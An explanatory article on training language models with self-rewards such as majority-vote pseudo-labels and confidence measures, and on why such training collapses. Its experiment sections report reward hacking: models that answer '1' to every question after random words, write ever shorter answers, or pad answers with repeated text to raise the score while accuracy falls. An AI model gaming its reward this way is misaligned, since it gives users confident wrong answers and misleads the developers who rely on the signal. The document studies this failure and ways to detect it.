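# How language models trained on their own consensus or confidence collapse and become confidently wrong

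## How a model can be rewarded for its own agreement or confidence

In reinforcement learning, a program scores a system's behaviour with a number called the reward, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Developers use it to improve the reasoning of language models in mathematics and programming, where a program can compare the model's final answer with a known correct one. In 2025 several groups found that accuracy improved even without the correct answers when they rewarded a model for agreeing with the majority of its own attempts, or for putting high probability on its own words.

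A reward computed only from the model's own outputs or probabilities is a self-reward. Early accuracy gains from training on a self-reward often do not last. In many longer runs, the self-reward stays high or keeps rising while accuracy falls, and the model ends up giving wrong answers with near certainty.

### The training loop

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary and samples the next token from that distribution. The same problem can therefore lead to different answers when the model tries it more than once. A complete response, including the reasoning and final answer, is called a rollout.

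Training makes use of this variation. For each problem the current model produces a group of rollouts (between four and 64 in the experiments below), and a program scores each one. A raw score means little, since an easy problem brings high scores all round, so the algorithm compares each rollout with the others in its group. A widely used method is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced. For a rollout with reward $r_i$ in a group of $G$, it computes an advantage, which Yang, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, define as

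$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r}$$

Here $\bar{r}$ is the average reward in the group and $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The algorithm then raises the probability of the tokens in rollouts with a positive advantage and lowers it for the rest. Two mechanisms limit how sharply the model changes. Clipping removes any gain from pushing the ratio between a token's new and old probability further outside a narrow band around 1, and a penalty discourages moving away from the starting model.

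Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the reward, so a group whose rewards differ slightly yields advantages as large as those from a group whose rewards differ widely. If all the rewards in a group are equal, every advantage is zero and the group's rewards don't change the model. The formula doesn't depend on where the rewards come from, so researchers could use a different source without changing the rest of the procedure.

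### Why correct answers run short

The usual reward is 1 if the model's final answer matches a gold label, the known correct answer to a training problem, and 0 otherwise. Someone has to supply a label for every new problem, even when scoring is automatic. Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) point out in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards* that mathematics requires expert solutions, and programming requires test suites and an environment to run them in. Yang and colleagues add that open-ended tasks may have several valid answers, and that people judging work near the limit of their expertise may need a model's help to find the errors in it.

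He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, argue that reliable labels become less and less feasible as models come to match or surpass experts. Zhao and colleagues give the same prospect as a motive for their method. This motive is awkward because, on problems for which nobody has a label, nobody could easily tell that training had gone wrong.

### Measuring spread, distance and accuracy

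Entropy measures how spread out a probability distribution is:

$$H(p) = -\sum_v p(v)\log p(v)$$

Entropy is zero when one outcome has all the probability and largest when all outcomes are equally likely. If eight rollouts produce three different answers, split five, two and one, the entropy of that split is 1.30 bits. An even three-way split would have an entropy of 1.58 bits, and a unanimous group would have an entropy of zero.

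The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

$$\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

The KL divergence between two distributions is zero when they are identical. Going from the five-two-one split to unanimity for the leading answer gives a divergence of 0.68 bits. The order of the distributions matters because KL(p‖q) and KL(q‖p) generally differ. The penalty in the training loop is a KL divergence between the trained model and the starting model.

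There are three common measures of accuracy. Pass@1 is the chance that one sampled answer is correct, which researchers estimate by averaging over several samples per problem. Pass@k is the chance that at least one of k samples is correct, and maj@k is the accuracy of the most frequent answer among k samples. These measures can differ widely on the same problem. A model that solves a problem one time in four has a pass@1 of 0.25 on it and a pass@8 of about 0.90. But if the model gives one specific wrong answer more often than one time in four, its maj@k on that problem approaches zero as k grows.

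### Two kinds of self-reward

The first kind pays for agreement. Zuo, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *TTRL*, a paper whose title stands for test-time reinforcement learning, extract the final answer $a_i$ from each rollout and take the most frequent one, $\hat{a}$, as if it were the gold label. Such a stand-in is a pseudo-label. The reward is then

$$r_i = 1 \text{ if } a_i = \hat{a}, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise}$$

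The "majority" answer is the one with the most votes, even if it gets less than half of them. In their main runs, Zuo and colleagues drew 64 rollouts per problem for the vote and trained on 32 of them. They repeated the vote at every step with the current model, so a problem's pseudo-label could change during training.

A softer variant of majority voting rewards each rollout with the share of the group that reached the same answer. Agarwal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used it as a baseline in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Entropy Minimization in LLM Reasoning*. Majority voting discards more information. *Distribution-Aware Reward Estimation for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) objects that it reduces a whole distribution of answers to one label, although the correct answer is not always the most frequent. Both versions need short answers that a program can extract and compare,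 which rules out most code and free-form writing.

The second kind of self-reward has no such restriction, because it reads confidence directly off the model's token probabilities. Let a response have $T$ tokens $y_1,\dots,y_T$, let $p_t$ be the distribution from which token $t$ came, and let $U$ be the uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The main versions, following the overview by He and colleagues, are:

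$$\text{self-certainty} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\text{KL}(U\,\|\,p_t)$$

$$\text{negative token-level entropy} = -\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}H(p_t)$$

$$\text{sequence log-probability} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t(y_t)$$

$$\text{raw probability} = \prod_{t=1}^{T}p_t(y_t)$$

Self-certainty and token-level entropy use the whole distribution over tokens at each step, while the other two use only the probability of the token drawn. Agarwal and colleagues sum the log-probabilities, whereas He and colleagues average them. With a sum, every further token can only lower the reward, so the choice between summing and averaging affects how long the responses become. The raw probability is the exponential of that sum. It ranks rollouts in the same order but greatly widens the gaps between their rewards. A rollout whose summed log-probability (in natural logarithms) is five units higher gets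 about 148 times the reward.

The summed log-probability of a response, averaged over everything the model might write, equals the negative entropy of the model's distribution over whole responses. Rewarding this log-probability therefore trains the model, in expectation, to write less varied responses.

The four measures of confidence usually move together, but not always. Suppose a vocabulary has four tokens. A distribution with 97% on one token and 1% on each of the others has an entropy of 0.17 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) and a self-certainty of 2.08. A distribution split almost evenly between two tokens, with only 0.01% on each of the other two, has an entropy of 0.70 and a self-certainty of 3.57. Lower entropy means more confidence, so the first distribution is more confident by that measure, but the second is more confident by self-certainty, where higher means more confident.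 The results differ because self-certainty gives every token in the vocabulary equal weight, so it rises sharply as the probabilities of unlikely tokens approach zero. Neither number is a probability of being correct, as Yang and colleagues warn about the entropy and likelihood measures.

### One group, two possible gold labels

Suppose the model produces eight rollouts on one problem. Five end in the answer 12, two in 15 and one in 9. The majority-vote reward makes 12 the pseudo-label, so the five rollouts that match it get a reward of 1 and the other three get 0. The rewards have a mean of 0.625 and a standard deviation of 0.484. Each rollout that ends in 12 gets an advantage of (1 − 0.625)/0.484, or +0.77, and each of the others gets −1.29.

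| Final answer | Rollouts | Advantage from majority vote | Advantage if the gold label is 12 | Advantage if the gold label is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 5 | +0.77 | +0.77 | −0.58 |
| 15 | 2 | −1.29 | −1.29 | +1.73 |
| 9 | 1 | −1.29 | −1.29 | −0.58 |

If the correct answer is 12, the self-reward matches the gold label's reward on all eight rollouts, so training without labels has the same effect as training with them. If the correct answer is 15, the self-reward stays the same, so it pushes up the five rollouts that answered 12 and pushes down the two correct ones. It also pushes each correct rollout down harder than it pushes each 12 up. Reward accuracy, the share of rollouts on which the self-reward equals the reward a gold label would have given, falls from eight out of eight to one out of eight. The only rollout scored correctly is the 9, which is wrong and would get no reward with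 or without labels.

With 15 as the gold label, two of the eight rollouts were right, so pass@1 and pass@8 are both above zero and training could build on those correct answers. But the reward depends only on the majority vote, which was wrong, so after the update 12 will probably win the next vote by a larger margin. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) illustrates the same cycle, in which training rewards a popular but false answer and that answer's share of the vote grows each round.

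Confidence rewards have the same problem, since none of the four formulas includes the gold label. Both kinds of reward depend on the starting model's frequent or high-probability answers tending to be correct. That is a reasonable assumption for many problems, but *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still identifies the lack of a formal framework for when such pseudo-labels are reliable as a gap in the field.

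### The results that raised hopes

Earlier methods had already relied on a model's agreement or confidence. In 2022 Wang and colleagues proposed self-consistency decoding, in which a model answers a question several times and the most frequent answer becomes the output, with no training. The same year Huang and colleagues fine-tuned a model on its own reasoning, keeping the responses that led to the majority answer. Minimizing entropy on unlabelled data goes back at least to work on classifiers in 2004. The papers of spring 2025 added reinforcement learning with a reward recomputed as the model changes.

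Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, used average token-level entropy. Agarwal and colleagues tried token-level entropy and sequence log-probability, and Zhao and colleagues used self-certainty, in a method they call Intuitor. The headline results, in per cent correct, were these:

| Work | Self-reward | Model | Benchmark | Before | After | With gold labels |
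|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues | Majority vote | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | AIME 2024 | 12.9 | 40.2 | – |
| Zhao and colleagues | Self-certainty | Qwen2.5-3B | MATH500 | 54.4 | 61.2 | 63.6 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | Token-level entropy | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Mean of five mathematics sets | 24.9 | 42.9 | 42.1 |
| Prabhudesai and colleagues | Token-level entropy | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | AIME 2024 | 11.0 | 27.0 | – |

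All four models belong to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. The first three are base models, which have only been pretrained, and the fourth is an instruction-tuned model, which was trained further to follow instructions. AIME is a hard American math contest for high-school students, and MATH500 is a set of 500 competition problems. The gold-label figures come from GRPO. RLOO, a close relative of GRPO, reached 43.9 in Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, slightly above the entropy reward.

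The jump from 12.9 to 40.2 on AIME 2024 drew the most attention, but Zuo and colleagues trained on the same questions they tested on, without the answers. The exam has 30 questions, so the gain amounts to about eight more correct answers per pass. On GPQA, a multiple-choice set of graduate-level science questions, the same model fell from 29.1 to 27.7. More surprisingly, a model trained on its own votes can become more accurate than those votes were at the start. On AMC, an easier contest, a 1.5-billion-parameter model finished with an average accuracy more than 20 points above its initial maj@16. Zuo and colleagues attribute this to the repeated voting, because the pseudo-labels improve as the model does. They also found that a model trained on one benchmark improved on the others, which is evidence against simple memorization of the test questions.

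Zhao and colleagues used separate problems for training and testing. They trained a model with self-certainty as the reward on the 7,500 problems of the MATH training set, with seven rollouts per problem. The model improved at programming as well as mathematics, rising from 9.3% to 15.3% on LiveCodeBench, while training with gold labels on the same mathematics problems left it at 8.5%. On MATH500, their version of the majority-vote reward did better than self-certainty and matched gold-label training at 63.6%.

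Prabhudesai and colleagues ran a control that is missing from the other headline results. Models lose points on these benchmarks when they put the answer in the wrong format, so part of any gain may come from better formatting. Rewarding correct format alone raised their model's AIME score from 11.0% to 15.6%, while the entropy reward raised it to 27.0%, so formatting does not explain most of the gain. They too tested on the training questions, except for GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. There the entropy reward raised the same model's score from 90.6% to 91.1%, and the format reward raised it to 91.3%. The format reward produced the higher GSM8K score for three of their six models. The models had little room to improve on such easy problems, so this does not refute the AIME result, but it is weak evidence that the gains carry over to unseen questions.

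Agarwal and colleagues say that for their method to succeed, confidence has to correlate with correctness and the model has to be capable at the task already. With their token-level entropy reward, Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct improved only from 40.6% to 41.0% on MATH500, compared with 52.0% when trained with gold labels. The researchers also used early stopping, ending training based on accuracy on a separate validation set. This is ordinary practice, but it requires labelled problems and ends a run before any later decline could show. The KL penalty would have done little to prevent a decline, because they gave it a weight of only 0.001 so that the entropy reward would dominate. Yang and colleagues report that when training on majority votes continued for longer, the initial improvement could give way to collapse.

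## Training on majority votes until every question gets the same answer

In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) kept training a model on its own majority votes long after its accuracy had peaked. Up to the peak, the run looked much like training with gold labels, but by step 1,200 the model was answering 1 to every question.

### The early match with gold labels

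The starting model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B. Each training step used 16 problems with 32 rollouts each, and all 32 served as both votes and training data. Rollouts without an extractable answer were not counted as votes, and the program skipped a problem if none of its rollouts had an extractable answer. The training algorithm was RLOO, which compares each rollout's reward with the average reward of the other 31. The KL penalty had a weight of 0.001.

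Shafayat and colleagues ran this procedure on three training sets: 12,000 problems from MATH, 919 AIME problems from 1983 to 2023, and DAPO, a harder collection of 17,398 problems drawn mostly from a competition-training website. They tested the model on AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC, none of which it had trained on, and averaged pass@1 over the three.

The model's peak accuracy was about double its starting accuracy, whichever set it trained on. On MATH and the AIME problems, training on votes reached the same peak accuracy as training on gold labels, within statistical uncertainty. On DAPO, accuracy with votes at first rose as fast as with gold labels, but it peaked after about 400 to 600 steps and then fell. The gold-label run kept improving slowly, and the peak accuracy with votes was about 75% of the gold-label run's final accuracy.

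Part of the early gain may have come from the model learning to finish its responses within the length limit. The researchers cut responses off at 3,072 tokens, and some of the starting model's sample responses reach that limit without giving an answer. A response without an answer cannot match the majority, so the self-reward favours complete responses even when the majority answer is wrong.

The three sets differ so much in size that a pass through one is hard to compare with a pass through another. Converting passes to steps, at 16 problems a step, gives a clearer picture:

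| Training set | Problems | Steps per pass | Outcome with majority votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAPO | 17,398 | about 1,090 | Peak at 400–600 steps, then collapse |
| MATH | 12,000 | 750 | Matches gold labels; collapse after more than two passes (1,500 steps) |
| Past AIME problems | 919 | about 57 | Matches gold labels for ten passes (about 570 steps) |
| Easiest third of DAPO | about 5,800 | about 360 | No collapse in three passes (about 1,090 steps) |

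The decline on DAPO began when the model had seen only 37% to 55% of the problems, each once, so repeated questions cannot have caused it. The AIME result is less reassuring than it sounds, because its ten passes amount to only about 570 steps, and the DAPO run was still around its peak at that point. Training on MATH stayed stable for much longer than training on DAPO, so the choice of problems matters as well as the number of steps.

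A larger model with different pretraining, Qwen3-14B-Base, behaved similarly. It stayed stable on MATH, gave mixed results on the AIME problems and collapsed on DAPO.

### What the model wrote after the turn

When accuracy on the DAPO run began to fall, the self-reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both rose sharply. The jump in self-reward means that the rollouts for each problem had started to agree almost completely. The optimization was still increasing the reward, as designed, but the reward no longer tracked correctness.

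The KL penalty was too weak to stop this. Its weight was 0.001, so a response's divergence would have to reach 1,000 nats before the penalty cancelled the reward of 1 for matching the majority answer.

The reason for the agreement is visible in the outputs. Asked how many positive perfect squares below 2023 are divisible by 5 (the answer is 8), the starting model began with a sensible plan to find the largest integer whose square is below 2023 and then count the multiples of 5 up to it. After 1,200 training steps, the model's whole response was the word "espionage", a dash and a boxed 1. On a question about an alternating sum of cubes, the trained model produced "drained", a boxed 1 and two stray words. The starting model had also got that question wrong, answering 4046 instead of 3159, but its answer was relevant to the question.

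Shafayat and colleagues describe the text before the boxed answer as essentially random and very high in entropy. The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so nothing in training except a small KL penalty discourages incoherent text before it. Entropy over final answers fell to almost zero while entropy over tokens was high. Someone monitoring only token-level entropy would therefore have seen plenty of variety and missed its loss in the answers.

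### Why a constant answer earns full reward

Shafayat and colleagues explain the outcome by the reward itself. Let $q_x(a)$ be the probability that the model's final answer to question $x$ is $a$. In a large group of rollouts, the most probable answer wins the vote, and the share of rollouts that earn a reward is the probability of that answer. Averaged over all questions, the expected self-reward is

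$$J_{\text{vote}} = \text{mean}_x \, \max_a q_x(a)$$

With gold labels $g_x$, the expected reward would be

$$J_{\text{gold}} = \text{mean}_x \, q_x(g_x)$$

A model that always answers 1 has $q_x(1) = 1$ for every question, so $J_{\text{vote}}$ equals 1, the highest possible value. Its $J_{\text{gold}}$ is the share of questions whose answer happens to be 1. On AIME, where answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, that share is close to zero.

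The argument is correct, but it doesn't explain why the model ends up giving the same answer to every question. $J_{\text{vote}}$ equals 1 whenever the model gives one fixed answer to each question, even if those answers differ between questions. With 1,000 possible answers and 919 questions, there are $1000^{919}$ ways to assign one answer to each question, and all of them are optimal. One is entirely correct, 1,000 give the same answer to every question, and nearly all the others give varied and mostly wrong answers. If optimality were all that mattered, training would be extremely unlikely to produce the same answer for every question.

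Theory that treats each question separately points to a different optimum, in which the model gives many different answers, each the one it favoured for that question at the start. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) contains a proposition that training on the majority vote drives the probability of the model's most likely answer to a question towards 1, whether or not that answer is correct. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* (2026) likewise describes training as collapsing the model onto its initial majority answer.

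Such a model would usually be more accurate than the one training started from. Suppose the initial vote is right on 60% of questions and a single sampled answer is right 40% of the time. If the answer that initially led the vote on each question took all the probability, pass@1 would rise to 60% and stay there. The model would give the same wrong answer every time on the remaining questions, which is harmful, but its average accuracy would not fall. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* offers the proposition as an explanation for falling performance, but the proposition alone cannot explain it. Accuracy can drop below its starting point only if correct answers that were winning the vote start to lose it.

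In the experiments in *Co-rewarding* (2025), the accuracy of the majority answer declined sharply in every setting under plain majority-vote training. The revised version of *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?* (October 2025), which covers both synthetic and real reasoning tasks, reports that training at first improved the model's feedback along with its answers, so each round of voting produced better pseudo-labels for the next. Prolonged training still ended in a sudden and complete collapse, so good feedback early in a run does not guarantee good feedback later.

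### Why training reaches that optimum

Training may not reach a solution even if it is optimal, because reinforcement learning strengthens only outputs the model already samples and changes the model in small steps from its starting point. Shafayat and colleagues expect the degenerate solution especially when it is easier to learn than the actual task.

Giving every question the answer 1 might be easier to learn than giving each question its own stable answer, which requires the model to read the question and work through it. All questions share the same network weights, so an update that makes 1 more likely at the end of one response can make it more likely at the end of others. This could start with questions where 1 already wins the vote, perhaps because it is a common guess when the reasoning fails.

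Hard problems provide many such openings, because the reward doesn't depend on how narrowly an answer wins. Suppose the leading answer to a hard problem has four votes out of 32 and the rest are scattered. RLOO gives each of those four rollouts an advantage of 1 − 3/31, or +0.90. On an easy problem where the leader has 28 votes, each of the 28 gets 1 − 27/31, or +0.13. The winning rollouts' advantages add up to 3.6 in both cases. An answer with an eighth of the votes therefore gets as much total reinforcement as one with seven eighths, although it is much less likely to be correct.

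Three experiments by Shafayat and colleagues bear on whether this account is right. In the first, they trained only on the easiest third of DAPO, chosen either by how often the starting model got each problem right or by how large its majority was. The second method needs no labels. With either method, the model did not collapse in three passes through the easy problems, which take about as many steps as one pass through the full set. Its accuracy became comparable to that of a model trained on all of DAPO with gold labels. Qwen3-14B-Base did not collapse on the easy problems either.

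This fits the idea that the model falls back on a constant answer when the real task is too hard, but it may also be that the training signal had mostly run out. On the easy third, the self-reward soon settled at around 0.9, so most groups were close to unanimous and gave the algorithm little to learn from. Shafayat and colleagues think this is probably why the model did not learn to exploit the reward, and they acknowledge that it could still collapse with more training. The experiment cannot separate the two explanations.

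The second experiment is a more direct test, because a model can no longer maximize its reward by giving every problem the same answer. The researchers had the starting model vote once on every problem and used the winning answers as fixed pseudo-labels for training. A model that always answered 1 would earn a reward only on problems where 1 had won that vote. Training became much more stable, and accuracy was comparable to that of the version with repeated voting. The fixed labels contained all the starting model's mistakes, so wrong labels alone were not enough to cause the collapse, which depended on the labels changing as the model changed.

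The result with stored votes is hard to reconcile with the finding that feedback improves during training. If later votes are better and drive progress, a model trained only on the first round of votes should fall behind. In this comparison it did not, and Shafayat and colleagues concluded that updating the labels may not always bring substantial benefits. Zuo and colleagues had credited repeated voting with lifting a model above its initial majority accuracy. Both findings can be true if the benefit depends on the model and the problems, but then the case for accepting the risk of updating labels during training is weaker than the early results suggested.

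In the third experiment, the researchers trained the model on the 30 questions of AIME 2024 without labels and tested it on the same questions. For nearly every question, the model settled on a single response. The self-reward came close to its maximum, and accuracy stayed high. The same reward can therefore also lead to a separate fixed answer for each question. The researchers suspect that with so few questions, each vote settles quickly and the updates then fade, while a steady supply of new problems keeps pushing the model towards a simpler rule.

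Knowing which answers earn full reward is not enough to predict where training will end, because the details of the algorithm also matter. *When Does Exploration Prevent Collapse?* finds that a bonus for rare answers, with a fixed coefficient, prevents collapse if it is added to the reward before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, but not if it is added afterwards. This is probably because the division increases the penalty for disagreeing as the group approaches unanimity. A single dissenting answer has an advantage of −2.6 in a group of eight and −5.6 in a group of 32. A bonus added before the division grows with the penalty, while one added afterwards can be too small to offset the penalty. The division is not necessary for collapse, since Shafayat and colleagues' model collapsed under RLOO, which doesn't use it.

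### Other ways to agree without being right

The drift to a single output has also occurred in another laboratory's runs and outside mathematics. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) tested majority-vote training on several models and subjects. Qwen2.5-3B, a smaller general-purpose model, improved for a while on science problems, then collapsed after 500 steps as it converged towards one output. Only mathematics-specialized Qwen models succeeded with this reward, and in the DAPO run even a model of that kind failed on harder problems.

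Agreement can also rise faster than accuracy without the model giving every question the same answer. *From the Inside Out* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B, a general model, on AIME 2024 and measured the majority ratio, $n_{\text{maj}}/N$, where $n_{\text{maj}}$ is the number of rollouts with the most frequent answer and $N$ is the number of rollouts for the question. The ratio rose much faster with majority-vote rewards than with gold labels, but accuracy did not improve to match. Shafayat and colleagues saw accuracy hold up on the same 30-question exam, but they used a mathematics-specialized model. This failure is harder to spot than a constant answer, because varied answers look normal until someone compares them with the gold labels, even when some are confidently wrong.

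A model that writes its own training questions can also reach agreement by asking questions so easy that every rollout gives the same answer. *SeRL* (2025) generates new questions at every training step, filters them for quality, diversity and difficulty, and rewards the answers by majority vote. The difficulty filter guards against a drift towards trivial questions, but its presence is weaker evidence that the drift happens than a measurement of it would be.

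### Stopping at the peak

Early stopping, which Agarwal and colleagues had also used, is the simplest way to keep the gain. Shafayat and colleagues held out 1% of DAPO, about 174 problems, as a labelled validation set and picked the step at which the model scored best on it. Accuracy on the other test sets was close to its maximum at that step, so any of the held-out sets could have been used to choose when to stop.

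Producing a couple of hundred gold labels takes far less work than labelling 17,398 problems, but those few labels determine whether the run ends with a better model or a useless one. For problems that nobody can check, developers would have to validate on easier ones and hope that accuracy on both peaks at the same point in training. The evidence that the peaks coincide comes entirely from competition mathematics, where the test sets resemble one another and the training problems.

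A high self-reward does not show that a model is still accurate. The self-reward was about 0.9 on the easy third of DAPO, where accuracy held, but it was also high after the collapse on the full set. KL divergence distinguished the two runs better. On the easy problems it stayed only slightly above its level in gold-label training, while on the full set it rose sharply as accuracy began to fall. A sudden jump in KL divergence could therefore be used to detect collapse without labels, at least when the collapse is this drastic. None of these experiments shows that KL divergence would also jump if a model were settling on wrong answers one question at a time.

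## Five self-rewards compared: reward rises while accuracy falls

He et al. tested whether the collapse under majority voting was peculiar to that reward or to the settings Shafayat et al. chose. They trained a small model, Qwen3-1.7B-Base, on the DAPO problems with each of five self-rewards: majority vote, self-certainty, token-level entropy, sequence log-probability (which they call trajectory-level entropy) and raw probability. They tuned the settings separately for each reward, so that none would fail merely because the settings suited another.

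Three of the five self-rewards ruined the model within one pass through the training problems. Majority vote and self-certainty lasted longer, though the researchers conclude that tuning can change when a self-reward fails but can't prevent the failure.

### What the curves measure

Each training step used 64 problems with eight rollouts each, so one pass through DAPO took about 270 steps. Training used GRPO, by default without a KL penalty, and allowed responses of up to 7,168 tokens. The tests were AIME 2024, AIME 2025 and AMC 2023, with accuracy averaged over 32 attempts per problem. The AMC results are more informative because the model is weak at the harder AIME contests. Even when it trained with gold labels, its accuracy on AIME 2024 stayed below about 12%, or fewer than four of the 30 questions.

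He and colleagues tracked several quantities during training. The group of eight rollouts from the first section, in which five answered 12, two answered 15 and one answered 9, shows how four of them differ:

| Curve | What it averages | If the gold label is 12 | If the gold label is 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority-vote reward | Rollouts that match the majority answer | 0.625 | 0.625 |
| Gold-label reward | Rollouts that are correct | 0.625 | 0.25 |
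| Pseudo-label accuracy | Problems whose majority answer is correct | 1 | 0 |
| Reward accuracy | Rollouts on which the two rewards agree | 1 | 0.125 |

Only the majority-vote reward is available without gold labels. The researchers had gold labels for DAPO but used them only to measure the training.

Reward accuracy can be misleading because it can be high even when the pseudo-label is wrong. Suppose eight rollouts give eight different wrong answers, and the program breaks the tie by picking one of them. Seven rollouts get a reward of 0, as they would with a gold label, so reward accuracy is 0.875. If the model later becomes unanimous on that wrong answer, reward accuracy drops to 0, even though the pseudo-label is no worse than before. Part of any fall in reward accuracy may therefore come from growing agreement on problems the model could never solve. A fall shows that the model is getting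 worse only if pseudo-label accuracy or test accuracy also declines.

Confidence rewards produce no pseudo-label, so He and colleagues took the most confident of the eight rollouts and checked whether its answer was correct. They plot this under the same name as the accuracy of the majority answer. Because a single confident response is not comparable to a vote of eight, a gap on this curve between confidence rewards and rewards that use a pseudo-label doesn't by itself show that one kind does less damage.

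The last two curves show average next-token entropy and average response length, neither of which requires labels.

### How the curves separate

Early in the run, majority-vote training matched or beat gold-label training on all three tests. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising while reward accuracy and test accuracy fell. Token entropy also dropped faster than it did with gold labels, so the model became more certain as it became less accurate.

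Shafayat and colleagues found the opposite for token entropy. Once their model had collapsed, it wrote nearly random text before the boxed answer. The two findings probably describe different phases of training. The main curves from He and colleagues stop at about step 260. In a separate experiment with the default settings, the same model collapsed at step 280, with collapse defined as reward accuracy below 1%.

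The 1% threshold is very strict. When every group is unanimous, reward accuracy equals pseudo-label accuracy, so a model below 1% answers more than 99% of problems incorrectly. The leading answer must have changed from correct to wrong on nearly all the problems where it had been correct, although the convergence theorem in the same paper assumes that the leading answer to a problem never changes.

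The split between reward and accuracy is harder to see for the confidence rewards, because the five-way comparison doesn't plot the rewards themselves. Token entropy stands in for the token-level entropy reward, which is its negative. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) measured certainty directly, sampling eight solutions to each LiveCodeBench programming problem from a model after 105 steps of self-certainty training. Certainty had risen for both correct and incorrect solutions, and the gap between them had narrowed. The reward can therefore rise without the model solving more problems, and it also becomes worse at distinguishing correct solutions from incorrect ones.

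### Short answers and repeated text

With raw probability as the reward, responses became too short to work through the problem. As with the summed log-probability, every further token can only lower the reward. Suppose the model gives each token a probability of 0.9. A response of 10 tokens then scores

$$0.9^{10} = 0.35$$

and a response of 50 tokens scores

$$0.9^{50} = 0.005$$

The short response gets 68 times the reward, although the model assigns the same probability to every token in both. To earn the same reward, the longer response would need an average probability of about 0.98 per token. If one rollout in a group of eight has 10 tokens and the other seven have 50, GRPO gives the short one an advantage of +2.6 and each of the others −0.4, whether or not the short one contains any reasoning.

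He and colleagues suggest that averaging the log-probabilities, or taking the geometric mean of the probabilities, would likely reduce this bias. But the average log-probability is already one of their five rewards, called trajectory-level entropy. The geometric mean is its exponential, so the two rank responses in the same order. Averaging does remove the penalty on length, since both responses in the example would score ln 0.9, or −0.105. But the model trained on that average failed in a different way, by filling its responses with repeated text.

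The model trained on token-level entropy did the same, and again the formula shows the incentive. Take a response with 200 tokens of reasoning and an average entropy of 0.5 nats, which earns a reward of −0.5. Now add 800 tokens of repeated text, so predictable that each has an entropy of only 0.01 nats. The new average is

$$\frac{200 \times 0.5 + 800 \times 0.01}{1000} = 0.108$$

The reward has risen from −0.5 to −0.108, but the model is no more certain about the reasoning than before. An extra token raises the reward whenever its entropy is below the average so far. Repetition easily produces such tokens, because a phrase that has already appeared several times is predictable. If the repetition starts before the answer and runs to the length limit, the response has no answer.

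A sum would remove the incentive to pad, since the total entropy in the example rises from 100 to 108 nats and the reward falls. But a sum also penalizes every useful step of reasoning, which brings back the bias towards short answers. Changing how the token scores are combined therefore changes only whether the reward favors long or short answers. Gold-label training avoids this because its reward depends on whether the answer is correct.

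Averaging over tokens doesn't always lead to long responses, however, because a short text in which every token is nearly certain scores as well as a long one. *Two is better than one* (2026) reports that training on self-certainty, which is also an average over tokens, reduced a model's responses to templates of about 100 tokens, with a token entropy between 0.03 and 0.17. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* also found that on programming tasks, responses shortened and entropy collapsed after the early gains. Which high-scoring outputs a model ends up producing depends on its starting habits and the details of training.

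### Why two rewards decayed more slowly

Majority vote and self-certainty kept the highest test accuracy in the five-way comparison, and neither collapsed within the single pass. The explanation He and colleagues give for majority vote is convincing. Its reward depends only on the final answer, so the model can't raise it with token-level shortcuts, such as shortening or padding the text before the answer, and has to change its answers instead.

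They attribute the slow decay of self-certainty to its comparison with a uniform distribution, which they consider less aggressive than maximizing probability directly. For example, suppose a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and puts about 50% probability on each of two tokens. If those probabilities shift to 99% and 1%, with everything else unchanged, token entropy drops from 0.69 to 0.06 nats. Self-certainty rises by only about 0.00003, because it weights all 100,000 tokens equally and only two of them changed.

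Self-certainty may therefore have little effect on the choices that decide an answer, which are usually between a few plausible tokens. The measurements are consistent with this. When the researchers varied the number of rollouts, token entropy under self-certainty stayed above about 0.8 nats throughout, whereas the two entropy-based rewards drove it towards zero. Responses stayed between about 800 and 1,400 tokens. Self-certainty seems to have changed the model little, for better or worse.

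The single pass is too short to show that either reward is safe. It ended at about step 270, and the default majority-vote run in the separate experiment did not collapse until about step 280.

### What tuning changed

He and colleagues varied four settings one at a time: the temperature, the mini-batch size, the weight of the KL penalty and the number of rollouts per problem. Temperature controls how varied the rollouts are. Values below 1 favour the most likely tokens, and values above 1 give unlikely tokens more of a chance. The mini-batch size is the number of problems used for each model update. With 64 problems per step, a mini-batch of 64 gives one update per step, while a mini-batch of 1 gives 64 updates before the model produces new rollouts.

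| Setting | Values | Majority vote | Token entropy, sequence log-probability and raw probability | Self-certainty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 0.6, 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | Unstable when low; at 1.2 stable for longer but with a lower peak | Collapse much later at 1.2 | Best at 1.0; less accurate at 1.2 |
| Mini-batch size | 1, 8, 16, 32, 64 | Collapse within 20 steps at 1; most stable at 64 | More stable when large | Little effect |
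| KL penalty weight | 0, 0.005 | Delays collapse by about 40 steps | Little effect | No collapse |
| Rollouts per problem | 4, 8, 16, 32 | Collapse within 180 steps at 32 and 220 at 16; stable for one pass at 4 and 8 | Earlier collapse at 16 and 32 | No collapse, no significant gain |

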